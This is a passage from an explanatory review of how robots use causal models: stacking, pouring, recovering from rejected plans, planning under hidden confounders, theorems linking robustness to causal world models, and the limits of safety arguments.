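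The graph also depended on how the researchers ran the simulations. PC found an arrow from drop height to success in the first dataset, but not in a second one with mostly lower drops. In a larger model of three drops in a row, it found an arrow from the second cube's success to the third's. That arrow exists partly because the program stopped each run as soon as a cube fell.

The larger model was meant for failures that show up late. In one example, each of three cubes sat 1 cm to the right of the cube below it and 1 cm towards one side. Every drop looked safe by itself, but in all three trials the tower fell when a physical robot added the third cube. The three upper cubes were 1, 2 and 3 cm to the right of the bottom one, so their combined centre of mass was 2 cm to the right of its centre, only half a centimetre from its edge. The correction found with the model was to centre the first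 cube from left to right. This moved all three cubes 1 cm to the left, so their centre of mass was only 1 cm off, and the tower then stood in all three trials.

The model's explanation for the failure was that the first cube was too far to the right. But all three cubes were equally far off relative to the one below, so the explanation identifies the nearest correction the search found, not the only cause.

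Across 40,000 simulated towers, the larger model cut failures from 81% to 20%. But applying the single-drop model to each cube in turn cut them to 18% with a twentieth of the training data. If every cube is nearly centred, small errors have little chance to build up. The researchers had earlier found that simulated and real stacks agreed only about 70% of the time, so failure rates on a physical robot could be very different.

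### Adding to an uneven tower

Centring each cube on the one below can fail if the tower already leans. Suppose a robot is stacking three 7.5 cm cubes and the middle one is 3 cm too far to the right. If the robot centres the top cube on the middle one, the centre of mass of the upper two is 0.75 cm inside the bottom cube's right edge. Placing the top cube 2 cm further left moves their centre of mass to 1.75 cm inside the edge, which leaves more room for error.

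In *COBRA-PPM*, Cannizzaro, Groom and colleagues (2024) built a system that can find such positions. Its causal model represents the true positions of the cubes, the robot's noisy measurements of them and its imprecise placement. The researchers first measured both kinds of error in 250 simulated towers and 250 simulated placements. Measurements were typically off by about half a centimetre, and placements by about 1.6 cm.

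To place a cube, the system considers 25 positions on top of the tower. For each one, it samples possible true positions and placement errors, runs a physics simulator, and estimates the chance that the tower will stand. It then aims for the middle of the region where those chances are highest. Because it simulates each tower, it doesn't need retraining for cubes of a different size or weight, whereas Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro's table would.

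The researchers tested it with a simulated Toyota robot on 50 random two-cube towers, with ten attempts at each. It succeeded in 471 of 500 attempts (94.2%), while always aiming at the centre of the top cube succeeded in 372 (74.4%). With perfect placement, it succeeded on all 50 towers, and the centre rule succeeded on 35.

The gap is too large to be chance, but the centre rule lacked both a physics simulator and an estimate of the robot's errors. The comparison didn't include a planner that has both but no causal graph. Such a planner would probably choose the same positions, because simulating a chosen placement already computes the result of an intervention. The researchers also ran the system on a physical Toyota robot without retuning it, but they don't report how often it succeeded.

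### What caused the spill

Average effects are often a poor guide to a single failure. Maldonado, Krumme and colleagues (*Robot Pouring*, 2025) simulated a robot arm pouring marbles from one container into another 6,000 times, with random amounts and container sizes. Using the PC algorithm, they found that spilling depends directly on how full the source is, how wide the target's rim is compared with the source's, and whether the marbles fit. Averaged over all pours, the chance of a spill was just under 50% whatever the target's capacity, because capacity matters only in combination with the amount poured.

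Their method therefore starts from a particular spill. It keeps all the actual settings except one, such as the rim width, and looks for values of that one that would have made a spill less likely. From those with a predicted spill probability below 10%, it picks the one closest to the original. In two of their examples, it recommends different corrections:

- The source was 51% full, and the target had 70% of its capacity and 70% of its rim width. The marbles would have filled only 73% of the target, so the narrow rim was to blame. Widening it to 89% of the source's made spills rare, but pouring fewer marbles would hardly have helped.
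- The source was 91% full, and the target had 69% of its capacity and a slightly wider rim. The marbles took up 132% of the target's volume, so no change of rim width alone would have worked. Starting with the source 53% full made spills rare.

Both corrections are for the next attempt. Unlike a full counterfactual, the method doesn't infer how the marbles lay in the pour that spilled, but this matters little because they will lie differently next time.

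Of 3,000 new pours, 1,216 spilled. The method found a better rim width for 1,191 of these, and 88.7% of the retries spilled nothing. It found a better fill level for only 718, and 86.9% of those retries spilled nothing. Changing the rim width fixed about 87% of all the spills, and changing the fill level fixed about 51%.

These figures have no baseline for comparison, not even a retry with the same settings. Some spills happened by chance. In one example, the method found no change that would help much and predicted that a plain retry would probably work, which 100 repeats confirmed. Spills were also rare on average when the target's rim was more than 10% wider than the source's, so always using a wider container might have done nearly as well. A real kitchen offers only a few containers, and the robot would have to measure them accurately, because a change of a few percent in rim width could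 determine whether it spills.

### Advice after a rejected plan

A robot can also use a causal model before anything goes wrong, when a safety check rejects its plan. In *Interventional Causal Circuits for Safe Robot Action Testing and Failure Recovery* (Vasantakumaar, Schierenbeck and Beetz, July 2026), a simulated PR2 robot had to carry a milk carton from a kitchen counter to a dining table through a narrow passage. Each plan consisted of five choices: which arm to use, and two coordinates each for where to stand at the counter and at the table.

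The system learned from 1,742 successful runs in an open space. It divides the possible plans into boxes and records how often successful plans fell into each one. It proposes plans by sampling from these boxes. When the simulator rejects a plan, a **causal circuit**, a form of the same model that can compute the results of interventions quickly, picks the choice most likely to be at fault. The robot then tries one new plan in which that choice comes from a better range. The rival simply drew another plan at random. Each method did the task 5,000 times with a good model and 5,000 times with one that the researchers had deliberately made worse:

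| Model | Method | Rejected plans | New plans per recovery | Time per recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Random | 97 | 2.04 | 24.0 s |
| Good | Causal circuit | 87 | 1.02 | 14.1 s |
| Worse | Random | 4,280 | 2.86 | 35.5 s |
| Worse | Causal circuit | 2,674 | 1.13 | 16.3 s |

The advice clearly saved time, but it isn't clear that it found the causes of the failures. According to the detailed formulas, the circuit attributes a failure to the choice whose value was rarest in the training data. Suppose successful robots usually stood to the left of the table. If a plan has the robot stand on the right and fails because a wall blocks the way to the counter, the circuit could attribute the failure to the robot's position at the table. The training runs took place in an open space, so they contain no information about that wall. Comparing the advice with a rule that retries the most common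 values from successful runs would test the causal part better than comparing it with random retries.

The system's most unusual feature is that it sometimes withholds advice. The model gives zero probability to any value outside the ranges it was trained on. If every value in a rejected plan lies outside them, the system reports this and suggests no correction. This is a sensible response to a lack of training data, but the system checks each value separately, so a plan that combines values within the ranges in a way that no successful run did would pass the check. The experiment also did little to test this feature, because the proposed plans came from the same model and so should rarely have left its ranges.

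Vasantakumaar and colleagues tested only this task, and all five choices concerned positions or arms. They haven't yet tried the system on a physical robot or with variables such as grip force and weight.

### Planning around a hidden cause

The simplest task gives the clearest test of causal reasoning. In *CAR-DESPOT*, a simulated inspection robot crosses a 12-cell grid to reach a goal. On the shorter route, a magnet that the robot can't detect disturbs its sense of direction 20% of the time, so that it moves at a right angle to its intended direction.

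The planner learned from 800,000 simulated records in which the robot acted on a reflex. In the cell next to the magnet, the reflex triggered an upward move 85% of the time when the magnet was disturbing the robot and 5% of the time when it wasn't. So 81% of the upward moves happened during a disturbance (0.2 × 0.85 out of 0.2 × 0.85 + 0.8 × 0.05). In the raw records, therefore, moving up works 19% of the time, but it works 72% of the time if the robot decides to move up regardless of the reflex.

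Both planners used the same search method and the same model, but one used the raw probability and the other the corrected one, so the comparison isolates the causal correction. The planner using the corrected probability took the shorter route in all 100 runs, while the other usually took the longer one to avoid the magnet.

The benefit was less certain. The corrected planner reached the goal in 53 of 100 runs and the other planner in 42, a difference that could be due to chance. The corrected planner's average reward was 21 points higher, with a standard error of about 12. When both planners used the true probabilities instead of the learned ones, the difference in average reward fell to 5 points, with a standard error of about 13.

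The correction was possible because the simulated records included the magnet's effect, which the robot couldn't detect when it planned its route. Cannizzaro and Kunze assume that at a real site, a survey team with suitable sensors could collect such records before the robot works alone. They also supplied the causal graph and chose the reflex's probabilities to produce confounding. Planning took up to 150 seconds per move, far too slow for most robots. Cannizzaro and colleagues proposed using the planner on their salt-mine drone, but described only experiments they had yet to run.

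Cannizzaro and Kunze point out that correcting for the reflex isn't always the best strategy, because the reflex contains information about the magnet. Before the robot acts, the chance of a disturbance is 20%. That chance rises to 81% if the reflex selects up and falls to about 3% if it selects left or right. A robot that checked its reflex before deciding could use it as a rough magnet detector, but the corrected planner ignores the reflex.

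## Whether reliable robots need causal models, and what those models cannot guarantee

Few robots that use a causal graph have been shown to work better because of it. There is also a theoretical argument that a robot, however engineers build it, can't do well under enough different conditions without learning what causes what.

### What an adaptable robot must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that agents that choose well under a large set of distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of their environment. They treat each shift as an intervention and show how to work out the causal model from the agent's choices alone.

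The following example uses numbers from an abstract one by Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*. A robot has to set its wheels for a dry or a wet floor before it enters a hall that it can't see. When the hall's cleaning machine is off, the floor is dry 70% of the time. When the machine is on, the floor is wet 90% of the time. An engineer doesn't know these figures but can tell the robot about changes in the hall and watch which setting it picks:

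1. The engineer says that the machine is off, and the robot picks the dry setting.
2. The engineer then says that the machine is off with probability q, and that otherwise someone has flooded the floor. The chance of a dry floor is now 0.7q.
3. The engineer lowers q until the robot switches to the wet setting. A robot that always chooses well switches when 0.7q falls to 0.5, which is at q = 0.71.
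4. Dividing 0.5 by 0.71 gives the engineer the 70%.

The engineer repeats this with the machine on, telling the robot that the floor has been left alone with probability q and that otherwise someone has dried it. The robot switches at q = 0.56, where the overall chance of a wet floor is 0.5, so the chance that an undried floor is wet with the machine on is 0.5 / 0.56, or about 90%. With the machine off, the chance is 30%, so the causal model has an arrow from the machine to the floor.

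Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all decision tasks of a certain type, the optimal choices under every such change determine the causal graph and the probabilities for everything that affects the reward. If the choices are only nearly optimal, the recovered model is approximate and may miss weak causal links. They also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to choose well under these changes.

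The theorem is about what information the robot has, so its causal model may be implicit. The robot's network may contain nothing that looks like a graph, and the robot may never use its causal knowledge to plan.

It also requires the robot to do well after changes to every variable that affects the result, including ones it can't observe, and real robots don't. The original version assumes that the robot's choice doesn't affect its surroundings, which is true of picking a wheel setting but not of pushing a box. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removes this assumption. But the algorithm in their earlier workshop paper has to start with the probabilities for whatever the action directly changes, and these are what a robot most needs to learn by acting.

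The theorem limits what a robot can learn from some training data. The corridor log from the first section fitted both a building where obstacles slow the robot and one where a slow robot attracts people. The best speed differed between them, so no training method could make a robot choose correctly in both buildings from that log alone.

### Agents that can reach many goals

A robot may have to pursue new goals in a familiar place, which is a less demanding kind of flexibility. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent able to reach a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned to predict the results of its actions.

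Suppose a robot's grasp works 90% of the time. An engineer asks it to grasp a cup ten times and to commit beforehand to either "at most k successes" or "more than k successes". A good robot commits to "more than k" when k is 8 and to "at most k" when k is 9. These two choices show that its grasp works between 84% and 93% of the time, and longer sequences of grasps would narrow the range.

For an action that leads to some result with probability P, the error in the recovered probability is at most

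√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The greatest number of steps in the goals is n, and the agent's chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. With n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 6 percentage points for the 90% grasp and 2 points for an accident that happens 1% of the time. The second bound is larger than the accident's probability, so the theorem allows for a robot that has learned nothing about the accident, although rare accidents often matter most for safety.

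Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method on a random simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The average error fell as the agent learned to reach longer goals, even though the agent failed completely at some of them. The theorem assumes that the agent observes everything, that the rules never change and that every state can be reached from every other. The last assumption fails when a robot drops a glass, because the robot can't get back to the state in which the glass was unbroken.

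Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proved related results for agents that do well only on average, choose partly at random and see only part of their surroundings. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) also follows up *General agents contain world models*. Nayebi notes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must learn distinctions its goals never test.

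Reaching new goals also requires less causal knowledge than coping with new conditions. Suppose pressing a button makes two levers on a box move together. A robot can plan any sequence of button presses without knowing whether lever A moves lever B or B moves A. It needs to know this only if someone clamps one of the levers.

### The case for scale

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour needs no internal model, because the world is its own best model. Richens and colleagues partly support him by proving that an agent that pursues only immediate results needn't have learned a model. For longer tasks, developers can hope that a large network trained on varied data will learn an adequate one without anyone drawing a causal graph. The theorems are compatible with this because they don't depend on the training method.

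The altered tasks of *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) provide a test of this hope. The table covers six of the benchmark's seven kinds of change. *JevVLA* (2026) and *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), whose model is called w²VLA, report success rates for large models without a causal graph:

| What changed | JevVLA | w²VLA |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 87.9% | 87.0% |
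| Background | 87.0% | 87.5% |
| Sensor noise | 83.1% | 88.1% |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.3% | 88.6% |
| Arrangement of objects | 84.1% | 67.3% |
| Camera position | 76.3% | 9.8% |

Changes in appearance lower w²VLA's score by less than two points, so a network can learn to ignore the background without a causal graph. *Look Before Acting* (2026) similarly reports 90% success at the first step of picking up fruit with unfamiliar objects such as flowers in view, and 100% at pouring a drink under new lighting. Changes in the position of the camera or the objects are harder to handle because the robot has to move differently, but JevVLA's scores show that large models can cope with much of this variation too.

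An average success rate can hide how a policy performs in the hardest conditions. *Leap-VLA* (2026) reports 53.5% success at the hardest lighting level and 55.6% with the hardest table textures. When the instruction named a different task, the policy tended to carry out the one it had trained on.

A policy can also be robust for the wrong reason. In *Colosseum V2* (2026), replacing the instruction with random words cut the success rate of the two-armed version of π0.5 by 91%, and paraphrasing the instruction cut it by 64%. The success rate of ACT, a simpler policy, hardly changed, probably because ACT ignored the instruction.

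LIBERO-Plus does not vary the physics, such as the weight of an object or the friction of the table. In the 2020 CausalWorld tests, policies learned almost nothing when every variable changed at once during training, but their networks were small by current standards.

When a hidden disturbance, such as a current pushing a boat, affects the result of an action, a model trained only on what did happen can't work out on its own what a different action would have led to. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that this holds however large the model or dataset. The remedy, as in Yang and colleagues' design, is to predict the results of both the action taken and the alternative, then add the difference to the observed result. This assumes that the action and the disturbance act as separate forces.

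With this correction, the same networks' predictions explained 86–96% of the variation in the counterfactual results on four simulators, up from 38–46%, without retraining. On a fifth simulator, of an underwater vehicle, the method reached 90–94%, but only with sixteen times more data, so the extra data helped as well as the structure. The correction would be less accurate where the effects multiply, as when a heavier block weakens every push.

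That study compared answers to counterfactual questions in simulation, a narrower test than comparing whole robots. In 2022, Li noted that nobody had yet developed or tested deep causal learning on intelligent robots. In November 2026, Yang and colleagues still said future tests should examine whether explicit causal mechanisms improve control beyond what equally expressive predictive models achieve.

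Current evidence favours large-scale training for teaching robots which features to ignore, provided those features varied in the training data. Varying a feature is an intervention, so much of what varied data provides is causal information. A causal graph helps most when a robot must predict the result of a change that its data never contained.

### Experiments that could do damage

An engineer can't always collect the missing data by experiment. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where patients have received a treatment. The doctor can't make random decisions to see what happens, so must already know how the treatment, diseases and symptoms are related.

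A robot that lacks such knowledge can sometimes run a weaker test. Suppose it needs to remove a bracket and thinks there is a 50% chance that the bracket holds up a shelf. It nudges the bracket lightly instead of pulling it out. The shelf moves on 80% of nudges if the bracket holds it up and, because of vibration, on 10% if it doesn't. If the shelf stays still after one nudge, the chance that the bracket holds it up falls to 18%. If it stays still after three nudges in a row, the chance falls to 1%.

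Safe exploration of this kind takes more trials and never reduces the risk to zero. It also assumes that a small push has a smaller version of the same effect as a large one, but a domino that only wobbles under a light touch can fall under a harder one.

A stricter rule is to reject any experiment that would cause serious harm under any causal graph the robot still considers possible. The robot will then never test some arrows, and it has to avoid plans that depend on them.

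### Simulators that share their designers' mistakes

Simulated experiments do no damage, but a simulator can be wrong about the same things as the people who built it. Suppose its designers set the coefficient of friction between the wheels and the floor to 0.5, when it is really 0.3. A robot braking from 1 metre per second would stop in 10 cm in the simulator and 17 cm in the building. If the robot learns from the simulator to start braking 12 cm from an obstacle, it will stop in time in every simulated test but hit the obstacle in the building.

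Engineers often respond by varying the uncertain values in the simulator. If friction could be as low as 0.2, the robot needs a gap of about 25 cm, even on floors with better grip. Varying the values also covers only what the simulator represents, so it would miss spilled soap if the designers had left that out.

Small errors in learned simulators can also build up. The survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, lists this as a persistent problem, along with transfer to the real world.

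The best check is to run some trials on the physical robot. *Colosseum V2* compared success rates in simulation and on physical robots across five tasks. Simulation didn't predict the physical rates exactly, but it did show which changes lowered success more. Engineers could therefore use simulation to choose which conditions to test physically, and use the physical trials to estimate the failure rate.

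### When the rules change

A causal model describes rules that held when the data were collected, and those rules can change. Wheels wear out, batteries age, and people who see the robot flash its light every day may start to ignore it. Yu and Inamura (2026) write in *Self-Evolving Cognitive Framework via Causal World Modeling for Embodied Scientific Intelligence* that causal reinforcement learning typically assumes a fixed causal structure. They propose a framework that would revise the structure as the robot works, but the proposal is conceptual.

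An explicit model makes it easier to find what changed. If worn bearings raise the corridor robot's battery drain, the rule for obstacles still holds, and only the drain rule needs new data. But detecting the change takes time. If the chance of high drain on slow, clear trips doubles from 10% to 20%, a robot comparing the two rates would need about 100 such trips, on average, for the evidence to reach 100 to 1 in favor of the higher rate. Only 7% of its trips are slow and clear, so it would need about 1,500 trips in total if it used no other evidence.

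*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) shows how a robot could plan when its environment may have changed. The robot treats each possible shift as an intervention on its causal model and tracks the probability of each, along with its uncertainty about its surroundings. The paper proves that the value of a plan keeps the mathematical form that standard planning methods rely on. But the robot can't consider a change that its model can't represent.

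To detect changes in people's reactions, the robot has to keep experimenting. If it withheld its signal on a random 10% of occasions, it would need about 2,200 occasions in total for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point change in how much signalling helps. It would also lose any benefit of signalling on the occasions when it withheld the signal.

A robot can also monitor itself without a causal model. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes monitors that need no examples of failure. One checks whether the policy's successive plans agree where they overlap in time, and another uses a vision-language model to check progress on the task. These can warn that something is wrong, but an engineer would still have to find the cause.

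### When a variable is missing

A variable missing from a robot's causal model is harder to detect than a changed rule, because every prediction may look normal until the robot acts differently. *Towards Causal Model-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) trains policies to withstand shifts in misleading variables, but its method for finding the whole causal structure assumes there are no hidden confounders.

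Engineers can drop that assumption if they accept a range instead of a single estimate. The earlier limits on how many of the operator's boxes a hard grip would drop follow the formula

P(drop and hard) ≤ P(drop | do(hard)) ≤ P(drop and hard) + 1 − P(hard)

The range is as wide as the share of boxes gripped softly, 1 − P(hard), and more data doesn't narrow it. In the earlier example this was 50 points. If the operator had gripped 98% of boxes hard, the range would be 2 points wide. These bounds can therefore be useful for a robot that does what people nearly always do, but they give little information about an unusual action.

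Sometimes the causal graph lets us calculate an action's effect exactly even though the confounder is missing from the log. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents the do-calculus, rules for deriving the effects of actions from logs and a graph. One of its standard cases is the **front-door** graph, in which the action affects the result only through something the log records.

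Suppose the glove sends a hard or soft command, and a sensor records whether the actual squeeze was firm. Hard commands produce a firm squeeze 80% of the time and soft ones 20%. Slippery boxes are still missing from the log. With the earlier drop rates now applying to the actual squeeze, the calculation is:

1. For each command, find the drop rate with a firm squeeze. It is 27.2% after hard commands and 4.8% after soft ones. The operator used the two commands equally often, so the average is 16%.
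2. Do the same for a weak squeeze. The rates are 54.5% and 10.5%, so the average is 32.5%.
3. Combine these averages according to how often each command produces each squeeze. For do(hard) this is 0.8 × 0.16 + 0.2 × 0.325 = 19%, and for do(soft) it is 0.2 × 0.16 + 0.8 × 0.325 = 29%.

In the raw log, by contrast, 33% of boxes drop after a hard command and 9% after a soft one. The method works because comparing squeezes within one command removes the influence of the operator's judgement. It fails if slippery boxes also loosen the grip by shifting in the hand, which might not be visible in the log. Kaddour and colleagues warn that many causal assumptions can't be tested with the data at hand, and some can't be tested with any data.

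When the range is too wide and no such graph applies, the robot can abstain and ask a person. If it abstained on 5% of 200 daily tasks, someone would have to help ten times a day. Stopping can also be unsafe, for example when the robot is carrying a hot pan. And a robot can abstain only when something looks unfamiliar, but a missing variable may not make anything look unfamiliar.

### What a safety argument could rest on

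A safety argument is a structured case, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A causal model can make such an argument much easier to support, because engineers can use it to break a rare accident into more common events and test those separately.

Suppose a robot hits someone only if its camera and its laser scanner both fail to detect the person, and the target is at most one such double failure in 10,000 encounters. Showing this directly with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 encounters without a double failure. If nothing causes both sensors to fail together, it is enough to show that each one fails less than 1% of the time, which takes about 300 failure-free trials per sensor.

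The saving depends on the causal graph being right to include no arrows from a shared cause to both sensors' failures. Suppose dust is in the air 10% of the time. In dust, each sensor independently fails on 10% of encounters, and in clean air neither fails. Each sensor then fails on 1% of encounters overall, but both fail together once in 1,000 encounters, ten times the target rate of one in 10,000. Trials run only in clean air would find no failures.

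Engineers therefore have to test directly for the missing arrow by setting the conditions that might affect both sensors. With dust in the test area, one sensor would have a 96% chance of failing at least once in 30 trials. The causal model helps engineers choose these tests, because any condition with a possible arrow to both sensors should be tested, but they still have to think of conditions such as dust themselves.

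A robot controlled by a large network may have no explicit model to examine. Richens and colleagues suggest extracting one from the policy of a capable agent and using it to check whether plans are safe. So far they have shown this in small simulated environments, and their error bound does not cover the rare events that matter most in a safety argument.

A causal model could support claims about which conditions matter, which parts of the system can be tested separately and what a change is likely to affect. Engineers would still have to measure braking distances on the actual floor, how often the whole robot fails and how quickly its monitors detect a failure. They would have to repeat these measurements after the brakes wear or the floor polish changes.
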